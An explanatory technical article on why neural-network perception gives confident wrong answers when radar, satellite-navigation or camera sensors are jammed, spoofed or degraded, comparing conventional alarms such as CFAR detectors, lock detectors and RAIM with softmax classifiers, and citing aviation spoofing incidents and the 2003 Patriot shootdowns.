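# Confident wrong outputs of learned perception when sensors are jammed or degraded

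## Jamming, degraded sensors and the ways perception can fail

Machine perception is the part of an automatic system that turns sensor measurements into statements about the world, such as a position, a track or the type of vehicle in an image. Cars, aircraft, drones and guided weapons depend on it. Fog, a dirty lens, a broken component or an opponent's transmitter can spoil the measurements. A conventional receiver or tracker that loses its signal usually reports the loss. A neural network, which learns its behaviour from training examples instead of following rules written by an engineer, often returns an ordinary-looking answer with a high confidence score. When that answer is wrong, it is a confident misoutput, and the output contains no warning for the person or machine that acts on it.

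### From antenna or lens to decision

The chain is clearest in radar, where the stages are easy to tell apart. The antenna collects an echo and a converter turns it into numbers. *mmSnap* (2025), a paper on networks of small radars, then follows a standard sequence. Fourier transforms sort the numbers by range, speed and angle. The software removes whatever does not move, and a detector keeps the cells that stand out from their surroundings. A clustering step merges neighbouring detections into one object. Finally, a Kalman filter joins the detections into a track by predicting where the object will be next and correcting the prediction with each new measurement.

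The detector in this chain is usually a constant false alarm rate (CFAR) detector. It estimates the noise level from the cells around the one under test and sets its threshold a fixed factor above that estimate. When a jammer raises the noise everywhere, the threshold rises too, and weak targets fall below it. So under noise jamming, a conventional detector tends to miss targets rather than report false ones.

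A neural network can replace one stage of the chain or nearly all of it. *CFARNet* (2025) replaces only the CFAR detector. Its network takes the radar spectrum on a logarithmic scale and scores each of the radar's narrow frequency channels by how likely it is to contain a target peak. Further processing then works out angle, range and velocity from the channels the network picks. The replacement has gone much further in synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds images of the ground from a moving aircraft or satellite. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces the field back to a three-stage design that Lincoln Laboratory proposed in 1993: pre-screening discards areas that clearly hold no target, discrimination separates real targets from clutter, and classification assigns a type. For decades, these stages relied on statistical thresholds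 and hand-designed features. Since the 2010s, networks have learned the features and the classification together, directly from the image.

In satellite navigation, the network often runs alongside the positioning chain. A receiver for GPS or another global navigation satellite system (GNSS) amplifies and digitises the antenna's signal, searches for the satellites' codes, tracks them, and computes a position from their timing. *Trends and Challenges in Next-Generation GNSS Interference Management* (2025) identifies several points in this chain where software can detect, classify or suppress interference, and one of the networks it describes classifies interference by its spectrum. Such a network analyses the signal, while conventional arithmetic still computes the position, and the receiver's own checks remain in place if the network errs.

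Peng, Gemar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Through Flare*, model how a camera turns light into an image file. The lens focuses light onto pixels, each pixel converts photons into electrons, and the electronics amplify the charge and round it to a whole number. A pixel in their camera holds at most 25,500 electrons. Every light level above that limit produces the same number, so the detail underneath is permanently lost. A laser can therefore jam a camera by saturating its pixels, without damaging the sensor. Lasers typically damage silicon sensors only at intensities six to nine orders of magnitude above the saturation level. Dirt and scratches on the lens spread the effect by scattering the beam into streaks and haze across the rest of the image.

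### Jamming, spoofing and plain bad conditions

The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide* defines jamming as emissions that do not mimic satellite signals but keep a receiver from acquiring and tracking the real ones. It defines spoofing as emissions that resemble satellite signals, so a receiver may track them as if they were real.

Radar engineers often use "jamming" to include spoofing. *A Unified Anti-Jamming Design in Complex Environments Based on Cross-Modal Fusion* (2025), for instance, divides jamming into suppression jamming, which covers the target's echo with noise, and deception jamming, which sends back false echoes that look like real ones. "Smart noise" does both at once. The aviation usage, which keeps jamming and spoofing separate, is more helpful for questions about alarms, because a receiver can often measure the loss of information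 caused by jamming, while the false information supplied by spoofing may pass every check on signal strength.

The usual measure of how much is left is the signal-to-noise ratio, the power of the wanted signal divided by the power of the noise. Engineers state it in decibels (dB):

$$\text{SNR}_{\text{dB}} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{P_{\text{signal}}}{P_{\text{noise}}}$$

Suppose an echo arrives with 100 units of power against 1 unit of noise. The signal-to-noise ratio is 100, or 20 dB, where every step of 10 dB is a factor of ten. If a jammer adds 99 units of noise, the echo is unchanged but the ratio drops to 1, or 0 dB. If the jammer brings the total noise to 1,000 units, the ratio is one tenth, or −10 dB. A receiver can still recover some signals at a negative ratio. Satellite signals normally reach the ground weaker than the receiver's own noise, and the receiver recovers them by matching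 them against a known code. But each method of recovery has a limit, and a strong enough jammer exceeds it. With a spoofer, the measured ratio can stay high because the receiver treats the false signal as the wanted one and measures its power.

Many sensor problems involve no opponent. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024), a survey of ways to catch a network's errors while it runs, groups hardware defects such as shifted pixels with snow, fog and darkness. In all of these cases, familiar objects look different to the sensor, which is called covariate shift. Noise jamming of a familiar target also fits this description because it changes only the target's image. Cleaning up the data or switching to a backup sensor may therefore help.

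Neither remedy helps with what Ferreira and colleagues call novelty, an object of a kind that was absent from the network's training data. The survey's example is a dog crossing the road when the network was trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes whose labels include no dogs. Even if the image is sharp, the network has no correct label for the dog.

### Four outcomes

Whatever degrades its input, a perception system can respond in four ways. It can still give the correct answer, give no answer and raise an alarm, give no answer without raising an alarm, or give a wrong answer with high confidence.

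When an aircraft's satellite receiver is jammed, the result is generally the "no answer, with an alarm" case. The position disappears, and the crew turns to ground beacons if any are in range. This is a nuisance and sometimes a danger, but the crew knows that the satellite position is missing.

*PaniCar* (Feldman, Shams and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how a detector can miss an object without raising an alarm. The researchers fitted a white Honda Civic with police-style lights and filmed it for 30 seconds through the front camera of a Tesla Model 3. The lights were off for the first half of the film and flashed during the second. They then ran four openly available object detectors on every frame. With the lights off, the detectors' confidence that a car was in view stayed above 0.9. With the lights flashing, it fluctuated, and for three of the detectors it dipped below 0.4. In one pair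 of images, the SSD detector's score fell from 0.98 to 0.03.

An object detector lists only the objects whose scores pass a threshold, so at 0.03 the car drops off the list. The path-planning software then receives a list with no car on it, just as it would on an empty road. Feldman and colleagues did not have Tesla's own detector, so their result cannot explain the 16 documented crashes of Teslas into parked emergency vehicles that prompted the work. But it does complicate the usual account of overconfident networks, because the detector's confidence fell, as it should have, and applying the threshold discarded that sign of trouble.

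The confident wrong answer is the most dangerous of the four because it gives the rest of the system something definite to act on. Systems without neural networks can produce it too. In *ICAO EUR/NAT Briefing on GNSS RFI*, from the UN's civil aviation agency, Niknejad (2026) warns that a GPS receiver may appear to have recovered from spoofing while false satellite data and timestamps remain in its memory. Position errors can return hours later, and only a complete power cycle or cold restart is certain to clear them.

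Alarms can also reject correct answers, which deprives the user of useful information. A system that rejects every answer avoids errors but is useless.

### Why a classifier has no way to answer "none of these"

A classifier is a network that assigns each input to one class on a fixed list. Its last layer computes a score for every class, and a formula called softmax converts the scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into numbers between 0 and 1:

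$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The results always sum to one, so they look like probabilities. The largest of them is what engineers usually mean by the network's confidence.

A classifier with three classes (truck, bus and tank) might compute scores of 4, 1 and 0 for a clear picture of a truck. Softmax turns these into probabilities of about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02, so the output is "truck" with 94% confidence. If the input is mostly noise, the scores might instead be −3, −6 and −7, much lower for every class, but softmax gives the same probabilities. It uses only the differences between the scores, which have not changed, so any information the low scores carried about the input is lost.

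The most uncertain output this classifier can give is one third for each class. That output is ambiguous, since a sharp picture of something halfway between a truck, a bus and a tank could also produce it. Whether noise leads to equal scores depends on what the network learned, because nothing in the formula ensures it. Ferreira and colleagues write that softmax is a way of normalising scores and that nobody designed it to yield meaningful probabilities.

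An obvious fix is to add a fourth class for "none of these". Many object detectors have one, called "background", and others score each class separately so that all the scores can be low together. That is how the car's score in the *PaniCar* test could fall to 0.03. But a network has to learn the extra class from examples, and no training set contains everything that is not a truck, a bus or a tank, let alone every way of jamming a picture of one.

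### What happens after a failure

Safety engineers use several terms for how a system behaves after a failure. *Automating Safety and Security Co-Design through Semantically-Rich Architecture Patterns* (2022) ranks three of them from least to most demanding. A fail-silent function stops when it fails, so that its wrong results cannot spread. A fail-safe function must also switch to a safe state. A fail-operational function must continue at the same level of safety after a stated number of faults.

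*A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) compares definitions of "fail-safe" and related terms across the literature and finds that they vary. Under the 2017 entry in Electropedia, the international electrotechnical vocabulary, a system is fail-safe if it can enter or remain in a safe state after a failure. Stolte and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which a fail-safe system reaches a safe state by giving up its function and moving to a well-defined condition. They define a safe state as one in which the system poses no unreasonable risk. A fail-operational system keeps its full performance after a failure. Between the two they place "fail-degraded" systems, such as a car whose limp-home mode lets it continue at reduced speed with an engine fault.

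The labels depend on which part of a machine they describe. In one of their examples, two electric motors steer a car, and one fails and goes slack. That motor is fail-safe. The steering as a whole is fail-operational if the other motor is strong enough to steer the car alone, and fail-degraded if that motor can provide only reduced but still safe steering.

Stolte and colleagues leave "fail-silent" out of their scheme, partly because silence is hard to define. If a component normally sends data all the time, a sudden stop is itself a message, and the next component can treat it as an alarm. The detector in the *PaniCar* test kept sending well-formed lists of detected objects with a car missing from them.

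All of these designs need a trigger. Stolte and colleagues concentrate on faults, meaning abnormal conditions in the system, and their definitions assume that the designers have already taken full account of the technology's limits. A network that misreads a jammed image may have no fault in this sense. The camera and processor work, and the network computes what its training made it compute. With no broken part to trigger the safe state, the system keeps operating unless something else detects the error.

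Researchers have proposed three ways to deal with networks that give wrong outputs without warning. One is to train the network to output a measure of uncertainty or to abstain. Another is to add an independent monitor that checks the network's inputs, inner workings or outputs, or compares them with a different sensor. The third is to train the network so well on jammed and degraded data that it seldom gives wrong outputs. *JointHRRP-Net* (2026) takes this third approach and learns to recognise the target and the jamming together. Most earlier methods either identified only the jamming or tried to remove it in a separate step beforehand. The camera system of Peng and colleagues has a similar aim. It combines an optical mask that weakens the laser with a network that fills in the saturated part of the picture, though the network infers that part from its training images because the sensor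 did not record it.

Even after an alarm is raised, it is hard to decide how a weapon should respond. Ferreira and colleagues note that complex autonomous systems by default hand control to a human driver or brake, but that a handover can be dangerous when there is no time to react, as can braking on a motorway. A missile cannot stop safely in flight, and the interference that blinds its sensor may also have cut its link to the operator.

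## How conventional receivers and trackers report a lost signal, and when they do not

Conventional receivers and trackers raise an alarm when incoming data differ too much from an engineer's model of the expected signal and noise. Jamming usually causes a large difference, which triggers the alarm. A false signal that fits the model does not trigger it, so conventional equipment is better than neural networks at reporting some kinds of interference but not others.

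### Power, phase and gain in a satellite receiver

A satellite receiver multiplies the incoming signal by its own copy of a satellite's code and adds up the products over about a millisecond. When the copy and the signal line up, the satellite's contribution accumulates while most of the noise cancels. The receiver does this with two versions of the carrier wave, a quarter of a cycle apart, which gives two sums called I and Q. The receiver can use these sums to compute the signal's strength and to check whether it is still following the carrier's phase.

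The strength is $I^2 + Q^2$ divided by the value that noise alone would give. Engineers usually quote it as a carrier-to-noise density ratio, which is the signal's power divided by the noise power in one hertz of bandwidth, expressed in dB-Hz. Around 45 dB-Hz is normal under an open sky. A one-millisecond sum admits noise from roughly 1,000 hertz of bandwidth, or 30 dB, so 45 dB-Hz leaves a signal-to-noise ratio of 15 dB. At 28 dB-Hz the ratio is −2 dB, which means the noise is stronger than the satellite's signal.

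Sabatini, Moore and Hill (2013) set a limit of 28 dB-Hz for the aircraft alarm system they designed in *A New Avionics-Based GNSS Integrity Augmentation System*. Below this limit, a receiver needs more than a second to reacquire a lost satellite, even in gentle flight. When the receiver loses a signal below the limit, the system estimates the reacquisition time and compares it with the time the application allows for an alert. It issues a caution if the estimate is shorter than the allowed time and a warning if it is longer. In earlier flight tests, reacquisition had taken up to 40 seconds.

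A lock detector watches the phase. As long as the receiver follows the carrier, nearly all of the signal lands in I, and Q holds only noise. If the receiver's phase is off by an angle $\varphi$, then, leaving noise aside,

$$\frac{I^2 - Q^2}{I^2 + Q^2} = \cos 2\varphi .$$

This average stays near 1 during good tracking. Once the receiver slips, the phase varies through every angle and the average drops towards 0, at which point the receiver declares loss of lock. As a rule of thumb, Sabatini and colleagues expect a slip when three times the phase jitter, plus the lag caused by the aircraft's own motion, exceeds 45 degrees. With a lag of 5 degrees, this limit allows a jitter of 13 degrees but not 14.

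The last of the receiver's own alarms is its automatic gain control, which works without a satellite signal. It adjusts the amplification to suit the analogue-to-digital converter. In quiet conditions, the gain depends on the receiver's own noise and hardly changes, but it has to change when a jammer adds power.

Ndili and Enge (1998), in *GPS Receiver Autonomous Interference Detection*, simulated a GPS receiver at San Francisco airport and subjected it to seven disturbances, including broadband noise, pulses, pure tones and a weaker signal from one satellite. They increased each disturbance step by step until the receiver lost lock, and left out what happened afterwards because the loss itself can trigger an alarm. Before the receiver lost lock, the typical error in the measured distance to a satellite grew from 0.8 metres to more than 5, and a normal receiver would have given its user no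 sign of this.

The signal power after correlation followed this error closely for nearly all the disturbances, so a power threshold could serve as an early warning. The gain reacted violently to pulses but barely at all when a single satellite faded, which makes it useful for telling the two apart. (On a real receiver Ndili and Enge could confirm the power and phase readings. Access to the gain would have required a hardware change.)

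One tone behaved differently. As it grew stronger, the power reading reversed direction, because the tracking loop had locked onto the tone instead of the satellite signal. So even simple interference can occasionally leave a conventional receiver tracking the wrong signal while its power reading looks normal. Ndili and Enge considered this very hard to sustain in practice, and they recommended checking the decoded satellite message as well as the power.

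### A radar threshold that follows the noise

Of these systems, the CFAR detector has the simplest model. It assumes that the noise power in each cell follows an exponential distribution and that neighbouring cells have the same average, $\mu$. If $\mu$ were known exactly, noise alone would exceed a threshold $T$ with probability $e^{-T/\mu}$. A false alarm rate of one in a million would then need a threshold of 13.8 times the average.

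An estimate from $N$ neighbours sometimes comes out too low, so the detector multiplies their mean by a somewhat larger factor, $a$. Averaging over all the estimates that chance can produce gives a false alarm probability of

$$P = \left(1 + \frac{a}{N}\right)^{-N}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad a = N\left(P^{-1/N} - 1\right).$$

The true noise level no longer appears in the formula, which is the purpose of the design. For 16 neighbours and one false alarm in a million, $P^{-1/N}$ is about 2.37, so $a$ is 16 × 1.37, or about 22.

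Take an echo of 100 units against noise that averages 1 unit. The threshold sits near 22, and the target is plainly visible. Now let a jammer raise the noise by 20 dB, to an average of 100. The threshold climbs to about 2,200, while the cell that contains the target averages only 200. For a target whose echo fluctuates from scan to scan in the way radar engineers commonly assume, the chance of detection is

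$$P_D = \left(1 + \frac{a}{N(1 + \text{SNR})}\right)^{-N},$$

which falls from 81% to about 0.02%. The false alarm rate stays at one in a million. The target disappears from the output, and the detector puts no other object in its place.

It is debatable whether this counts as an alarm. If the radar had kept its old threshold of 22, noise averaging 100 would have crossed it in about 80% of all cells, and no operator could have missed that. The CFAR detector removes these false detections, so the sky looks empty. The hundredfold rise in the noise estimate is still a warning, but the operator sees it only if the designers chose to display it.

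The model also accounts only for noise. A false echo that stands out from its surroundings crosses the threshold just as a real one would, and the one-in-a-million figure does not apply to it.

### Trackers and the missing update

A tracker can report missing detections because it has predicted where the next one should appear. Trackers usually delete a track after a set number of missed updates, say five. In the radar example, a target in clear conditions goes undetected on 19% of scans, so five misses in a row happen by chance about once in 3,600 sequences. Under the jamming, they are nearly certain. The tracker reports the loss after five scans, and the chance that the report is wrong is easy to calculate.

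When a detection does arrive, the tracker checks whether it belongs. Along with each prediction, the Kalman filter computes how far the real measurement should scatter around it. The difference between measurement and prediction is the innovation, $\nu$. With $S$ for its predicted covariance, the test statistic is

$$q = \nu^{\mathsf T} S^{-1} \nu ,$$

which follows a chi-square distribution if the filter's model is right. In one dimension this is just the miss distance in standard deviations, squared. If the filter predicts a range of 10,000 metres with a scatter of 20 metres and the radar measures 10,070, the statistic is 3.5², or about 12. A correct measurement exceeds 10.8 only once in a thousand times, so a filter with that limit rejects the reading and carries on from its prediction.

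Each rejected or missing update makes the prediction less certain, so $S$ grows and the region of acceptable measurements widens. A track that has coasted for a while can therefore pick up a stray echo that would have fallen outside the region a few scans earlier, and a track that should have been deleted continues on the wrong object. Deleting tracks sooner reduces this risk but discards more good tracks during short gaps.

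Slow errors are harder to detect. An error that grows by half a standard deviation per update passes every test, and the filter keeps moving its prediction towards the false value. *A survey of GNSS receiver autonomous integrity monitoring* (2025) discusses this problem for ageing satellite equipment and drifting clocks. One remedy is to average the innovations over a time window. Detection takes longer when the drift is slower, though adding a second filter that monitors the rate of change cut the delay by more than a third.

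Correlation trackers, which follow an object through a series of images, start out with the same weakness as a softmax classifier. The tracker slides a template of the target across the new image, computes a match score at every position and takes the highest. Some position always scores highest, even in pure noise. Engineers add a check called the peak-to-sidelobe ratio:

$$\text{PSR} = \frac{\text{peak} - \text{mean of the remaining scores}}{\text{standard deviation of the remaining scores}}$$

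The remaining scores exclude a small window around the peak. In a map of 64 by 64 independent noise values, the largest is typically 3 to 4 standard deviations above the mean, while a clear match might reach 30. With a limit set between these values, the tracker can report that it has lost the target when the peak falls below the limit. This works well for fog or a saturated image, but poorly when a second object looks like the target, because the lookalike also produces a sharp peak.

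### Checking the satellites against each other

Receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM) checks whether satellite measurements contradict one another. A position fix has four unknowns: three coordinates and the receiver's clock error. Four satellites are enough to solve for them, but the solution fits the measurements exactly even when they are wrong. A fifth satellite lets the receiver detect a contradiction. With a sixth, it can also identify the faulty satellite, because five remain to test after it removes one.

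Near an approximate position, the measured distances $y$ depend on the unknowns $x$ through a matrix $G$, which contains the directions to the satellites:

$$y = Gx + \varepsilon .$$

The receiver picks the $\hat{x}$ that makes the squared mismatches smallest and computes what is left over, the residuals:

$$\hat{x} = (G^{\mathsf T}G)^{-1}G^{\mathsf T}y, \qquad r = y - G\hat{x}.$$

If the errors $\varepsilon$ are independent and Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, then $r^{\mathsf T}r/\sigma^2$ follows a chi-square distribution with $n - 4$ degrees of freedom for $n$ satellites. For six satellites, a threshold of 23 gives one false alarm in 100,000 tests. If $\sigma$ is 5 metres, the receiver raises the alarm when the norm of the residual vector, $\lVert r \rVert$, exceeds about 24 metres.

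If one satellite's distance is wrong by 100 metres, the fit absorbs part of the error by shifting the position. With six satellites, about 58 metres typically remain in the residuals, well over the limit. But the share that remains depends on the satellites' geometry. If the faulty satellite is in a part of the sky where no other can stand in for it, only 20 metres may remain, and the test will usually miss the error.

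The protection level accounts for this worst case. For each satellite, the receiver calculates the ratio of horizontal position error to the test statistic. It takes the satellite with the highest ratio and computes the position error from a fault just large enough for the test to detect with the required probability. This gives a bound on the position errors that can go undetected. According to the survey, the receiver declares itself unavailable if this bound exceeds the alert limit, which is the largest error the user can tolerate. The receiver then raises an integrity alarm without having detected a fault, because the satellites are too few or too badly placed for the check to be of much use.

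In the survey's scheme, the dangerous case occurs when the true error exceeds the alert limit but the protection level stays below it. The alarm stays off, so the user trusts a position that could cause an accident.

### Why a consistent false signal passes

RAIM assumes that errors strike satellites separately, or a few at a time. Spoofing can shift all the measurements together. Let $d$ be a false displacement in position and clock, and suppose a spoofer changes each distance by exactly the amount that this displacement would cause. The measurements become $y + Gd$, and the receiver computes

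$$\hat{x}' = (G^{\mathsf T}G)^{-1}G^{\mathsf T}(y + Gd) = \hat{x} + d .$$

The new residuals are

$$r' = (y + Gd) - G(\hat{x} + d) = y - G\hat{x} = r .$$

The test statistic stays exactly the same even though the position has moved by the full displacement. If the false position lies 1,000 metres to the east, a satellite low in the east appears 1,000 metres nearer, one low in the west appears 1,000 metres farther away, and the distance to one overhead does not change. An aircraft actually at the false position would measure the same distances. Over longer displacements $G$ changes too, but this does little to help detect the error, because the receiver recalculates $G$ around the false position.

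Adding satellites makes no difference as long as the spoofer controls all of them. The protection level does not reveal the error either. Classic RAIM calculates it from the satellites' geometry, the assumed noise and the chosen error probabilities, none of which measures the displacement, so a receiver can be 100 kilometres off and still compute a bound of a few dozen metres.

The proof applies only when the attacker controls every satellite signal the receiver tracks. If the receiver tracks some real satellites alongside false ones, the two groups disagree and the residuals grow. Comparing the satellite position with that of an inertial unit, which calculates movement from accelerations, can also help, because a sudden jump in the satellite position fails the innovation test. On many aircraft, however, the satellite position also corrects the inertial one. IFALPA's *GNSS Radio Frequency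 Interference and Signal Manipulation*, a bulletin from the international federation of airline pilots, warns that false satellite data can override more robust sensors.

Galileo, the European satellite navigation system, has fully supported authentication of its navigation messages since July 2025, and Airbus has used the service in flight tests. Receivers can use the cryptographic signature to check who produced a message, which no consistency test can establish. The signature gives less protection against someone who records genuine signals and rebroadcasts them with a delay.

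### Aircraft that accepted false positions

Airlines are familiar with GPS receivers that report a lost signal. The industry association IATA counts GPS losses in data recorded on its members' aircraft, and its *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) reports 28.1 per 1,000 flights in 2021, 56.1 in 2024 and a provisional 57.1 in 2025. IATA writes that crews notice jamming immediately, but that spoofing can give them a false position, sometimes without a cockpit warning.

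IATA's figures also miss false signals that a receiver accepts, because they count only reported losses. In early 2026 IATA was still developing a measure for spoofing. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, maps jamming using an integrity category that aircraft broadcast with their positions. The scale runs from 0, for an uncertainty of more than 20 nautical miles, to 11, for 7.5 metres or less, and EASA sets the threshold between good and bad at 7. A receiver that has accepted a consistent false signal can still supply a good category.

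Estimates of spoofing vary widely. OPSGROUP's *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024) estimated that spoofing affected 1,500 flights a day in the summer of 2024, up from 300 earlier that year. OPSGROUP is an association of flight operators, and it compiled the report with 950 participants. EASA counted about 6,000 incidents in 2025, a quarter of them during approach, according to RNT Foundation's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026). The same article cites a belief that the true number is 50 times the reported one. That would be 300,000 a year, the same order of magnitude as OPSGROUP's summer rate extended over a year.

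The first wave of GPS spoofing in civil aviation came in September 2023 around Baghdad. OPSGROUP's *Technical Guide GPS Spoofing* (2024) describes about 20 reports from that month. Some of the crews could no longer navigate on their own and needed headings from air traffic control. OPSGROUP also describes an undated case over southern Turkey in which both GPS positions on a business jet showed it over Beirut, about 120 nautical miles away. A second receiver is a sound precaution in case one breaks, but here both received the same false signals and gave matching false positions.

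A more ambiguous case involved an Airbus A319 of the Romanian airline Dan Air, which was descending towards Bacău on 2 December 2025. BEA's *Serious incident to the Airbus A319 registered YR-URS operated by Dan Air*, a notice from the French accident investigators, gives preliminary data from Romania. Fault messages for both GPS receivers came up several times, yet the aircraft showed "HIGH ACCURACY" and ended up about 4 nautical miles to the right of the radio beam that marks the approach to the runway. The terrain warning went off while the crew were trying to get back to the beam. They climbed, asked the controllers for headings and landed safely.

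Dan Air's internal inquiry mentions spoofing, though the notice does not, according to a report in the Romanian newspaper Deșteptarea published while the national authority's investigation was still open. If the airline is right, the receivers raised an alarm part of the time. That may be worse than it sounds, because a crew that sees a fault message clear has some reason to believe the position that follows. In September 2026, flight-tracking services showed a flight bound for Sialkot in Pakistan landing in Indian-administered Kashmir. Geo News' *GPS spoofing likely made Sialkot-bound flight appear to land in IIOJK* (2026) gives spoofing only as the probable cause.

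Two ships ran aground at the Israeli ports of Haifa and Ashdod in January 2024 after large GPS errors. According to the survey of integrity monitoring, their receivers failed to warn the crews in time.

A false position can also trigger false warnings in other systems. An aircraft's ground proximity warning system compares the aircraft's position with a terrain map, so a wrong position can make it warn of mountains that are not there. OPSGROUP's workgroup ranked this as its greatest safety concern, because the system may keep malfunctioning after the real signal returns and crews get used to ignoring it. On 27 July 2025, a Boeing 737 near Tel Aviv lost both GPS receivers and got a "Pull up" warning, according to a report from The Aviation Herald in RNT Foundation's *"PULL UP, PULL UP!" yet again*. The receivers reported their failure, but the warning system still gave a false warning.

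### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Navigation receivers measure position, while classifying an object requires a different kind of rule. Two accidents in the 2003 Iraq war show how conventional software can misclassify an object without indicating any uncertainty.

Shortly before three in the morning local time on 23 March, a US Patriot air defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot computer classified tracks by their flight profile and other characteristics. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, were very broad because they had to cover the many types in use worldwide. The Tornado met these criteria as it began its descent. The Patriot crew saw the symbol for a missile coming straight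 at them and had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

As a second check, the battery sent a coded identification request, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply. The British inquiry concluded that the Tornado's transponder had failed, most likely through a loss of power. Some power failures triggered no cockpit warning, so the aircrew did not know it had failed. The battery could also have tried an older, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it.

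The missing transponder reply could have meant a hostile missile or a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder, and the Patriot's rules treated it as evidence of a missile. One recommendation after the accident was to make the Tornado's cockpit warning work for every type of transponder failure. The inquiry also found that the track would probably have been reclassified if the battery had waited, because the Tornado's flight path was changing.

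On 2 April a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The Defense Science Board (2005), an advisory panel to the US defence secretary, wrote that the system had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. But Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, wrote that the radar displayed a missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference between radars. In his account, the operator brought the battery to readiness without realising that it would then fire automatically, and the interceptor hit the F/A-18 for reasons that investigators could not establish.

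The difference matters for the argument about alarms because the board says the software put a real object into the wrong class, whereas Scharre says interference created a track where there was no object. Noise jamming of a CFAR detector should almost never do that. The board cautions in its public summary that the data were often too thin to settle the exact causes, and its full report is classified. Scharre relied partly on a 2005 magazine article and on correspondence with John Hawley, who had studied the accidents for the US Army. These sources are too limited to choose between the two accounts, but in both, conventional software presented a false target as a real one.

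Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, adds that a series of operational tests had already revealed the misclassification problem. The findings were never included in the operators' training, and the Patriot community taught its crews to trust the system without question. American batteries fired on 11 occasions in the war, successfully engaging ballistic missiles in nine and bringing down friendly aircraft in two.

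That is 18% of the engagements, but it does not necessarily mean the error rate per aircraft was high. The Defense Science Board pointed out that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties among 60 Patriot units, so the radars may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. With about 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, a classifier can be right almost always, and friendly aircraft can still make up a large share of the objects it labels as missiles. This is true whether the classifier uses written rules or a neural network.

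### Which interference sets off the alarm

A conventional alarm is reliable when interference removes information. Noise strong enough to break lock, a blocked antenna or a blinded camera leaves the data visibly short of what the model requires. The alarm is nearly as reliable for a sudden fault on one satellite, provided enough healthy satellites remain in good positions. Under weaker jamming, it is reliable only if the receiver also monitors power or gain, because Ndili and Enge's simulated receiver became more than six times less accurate before it lost lock. Radar operators need a tracker or a visible noise reading to know that jamming has emptied the screen.

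When interference supplies false information, these checks detect it only if it contradicts something they measure. They will catch a careless spoofer but not one who keeps the signals consistent. They also will not flag a Patriot track that fits the criteria for a missile, even if that classification is wrong.

The US Army appears to prefer that pilots have no satellite position rather than a wrong one. Some tests at its White Sands range in New Mexico involve spoofing, and UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *NTSB Investigates GPS Jamming in New Mexico Plane Crash* (2026) reports that the Army surrounded the range with powerful jammers to keep the false signals from misleading civilian aircraft. But US accident investigators are examining whether the jamming played a part in the fatal crash of a medical flight in May 2026.

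## Why neural networks stay confident when the signal is gone

Unlike a conventional alarm, which compares incoming data with an engineer's model of signal and noise, a classifier bases its confidence only on how far the top class's score exceeds the others. Ordinary training does little to shrink that gap when the input is unreadable. The resulting overconfidence is severe in classifiers with a fixed list of classes and in some vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. Object detectors are a partial exception, because in bad conditions they mostly miss objects rather than report ones that aren't there.

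### A fixed list and a loss that never reaches zero

Softmax cannot return "none of these", even for pure noise. With two classes, the result depends on a single number, the gap $g$ between the two raw scores, which engineers call logits:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-g}}$$

A gap of 0 gives a confidence of 0.5, a gap of 2 gives 0.88, and a gap of 10 gives 0.99995. If these confidences were accurate, the network would be wrong about once in 8 answers at a gap of 2 and once in 22,000 at a gap of 10.

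Training widens the gap. The optimiser reduces the cross-entropy loss, which for each training image is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the correct class. For a correct answer, the loss is 0.127 when the gap is 2 and 0.00005 when it is 10. No finite gap brings the loss to zero, so even after the network classifies every training image correctly, the optimiser can lower the loss further by enlarging all the scores. This does little harm on clean data, where confident answers are nearly always right. But a standard training set contains no unreadable images for which equal probabilities are the correct answer, so nothing in the loss keeps the gap small on noise.

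In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and then gave it smoothed random noise. Its average confidence was 0.83 on the noise, against 0.95 on test photographs. When they added noise images to the training set and rewarded the classifier for giving all ten classes equal probability on them, its confidence on noise fell to 0.10, the lowest value that ten classes allow. The error rate on photographs stayed at 8.87%.

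But the improvement barely extended to clear photographs from CIFAR-100, which contains other kinds of objects. Average confidence on them fell only from 0.764 to 0.761. The size of the original problem also varied between networks. A network trained on handwritten digits averaged only 0.46 confidence on noise, and a simple confidence threshold separated noise from digits almost perfectly. For the CIFAR-10 network, a threshold that kept 95% of the genuine photographs also let through 82% of the noise.

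### Features that leave out image quality

A network trained to name objects learns features that differ between classes and learns to ignore whatever varies within a class, such as lighting or moderate blur. This lets it recognise a car in the rain, but leaves little record in the output of how heavy the rain was. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) measured this loss in *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*. They damaged ordinary photographs with noise, blur, compression and similar effects at five levels of severity, and checked whether detectors' confidence could separate damaged images from clean ones.

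Becker and colleagues report AUROC, the probability that a random damaged image is scored as more likely to be damaged than a random clean one, so 50% is chance. Raw confidence reached 53% at the mildest level of damage and 78% at the most severe. Simple statistics of a detector's inner layers reached 64% and 86%. They took the two kinds of score from different detectors, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the inner layers contain information about image quality that the confidence score largely does not reflect.

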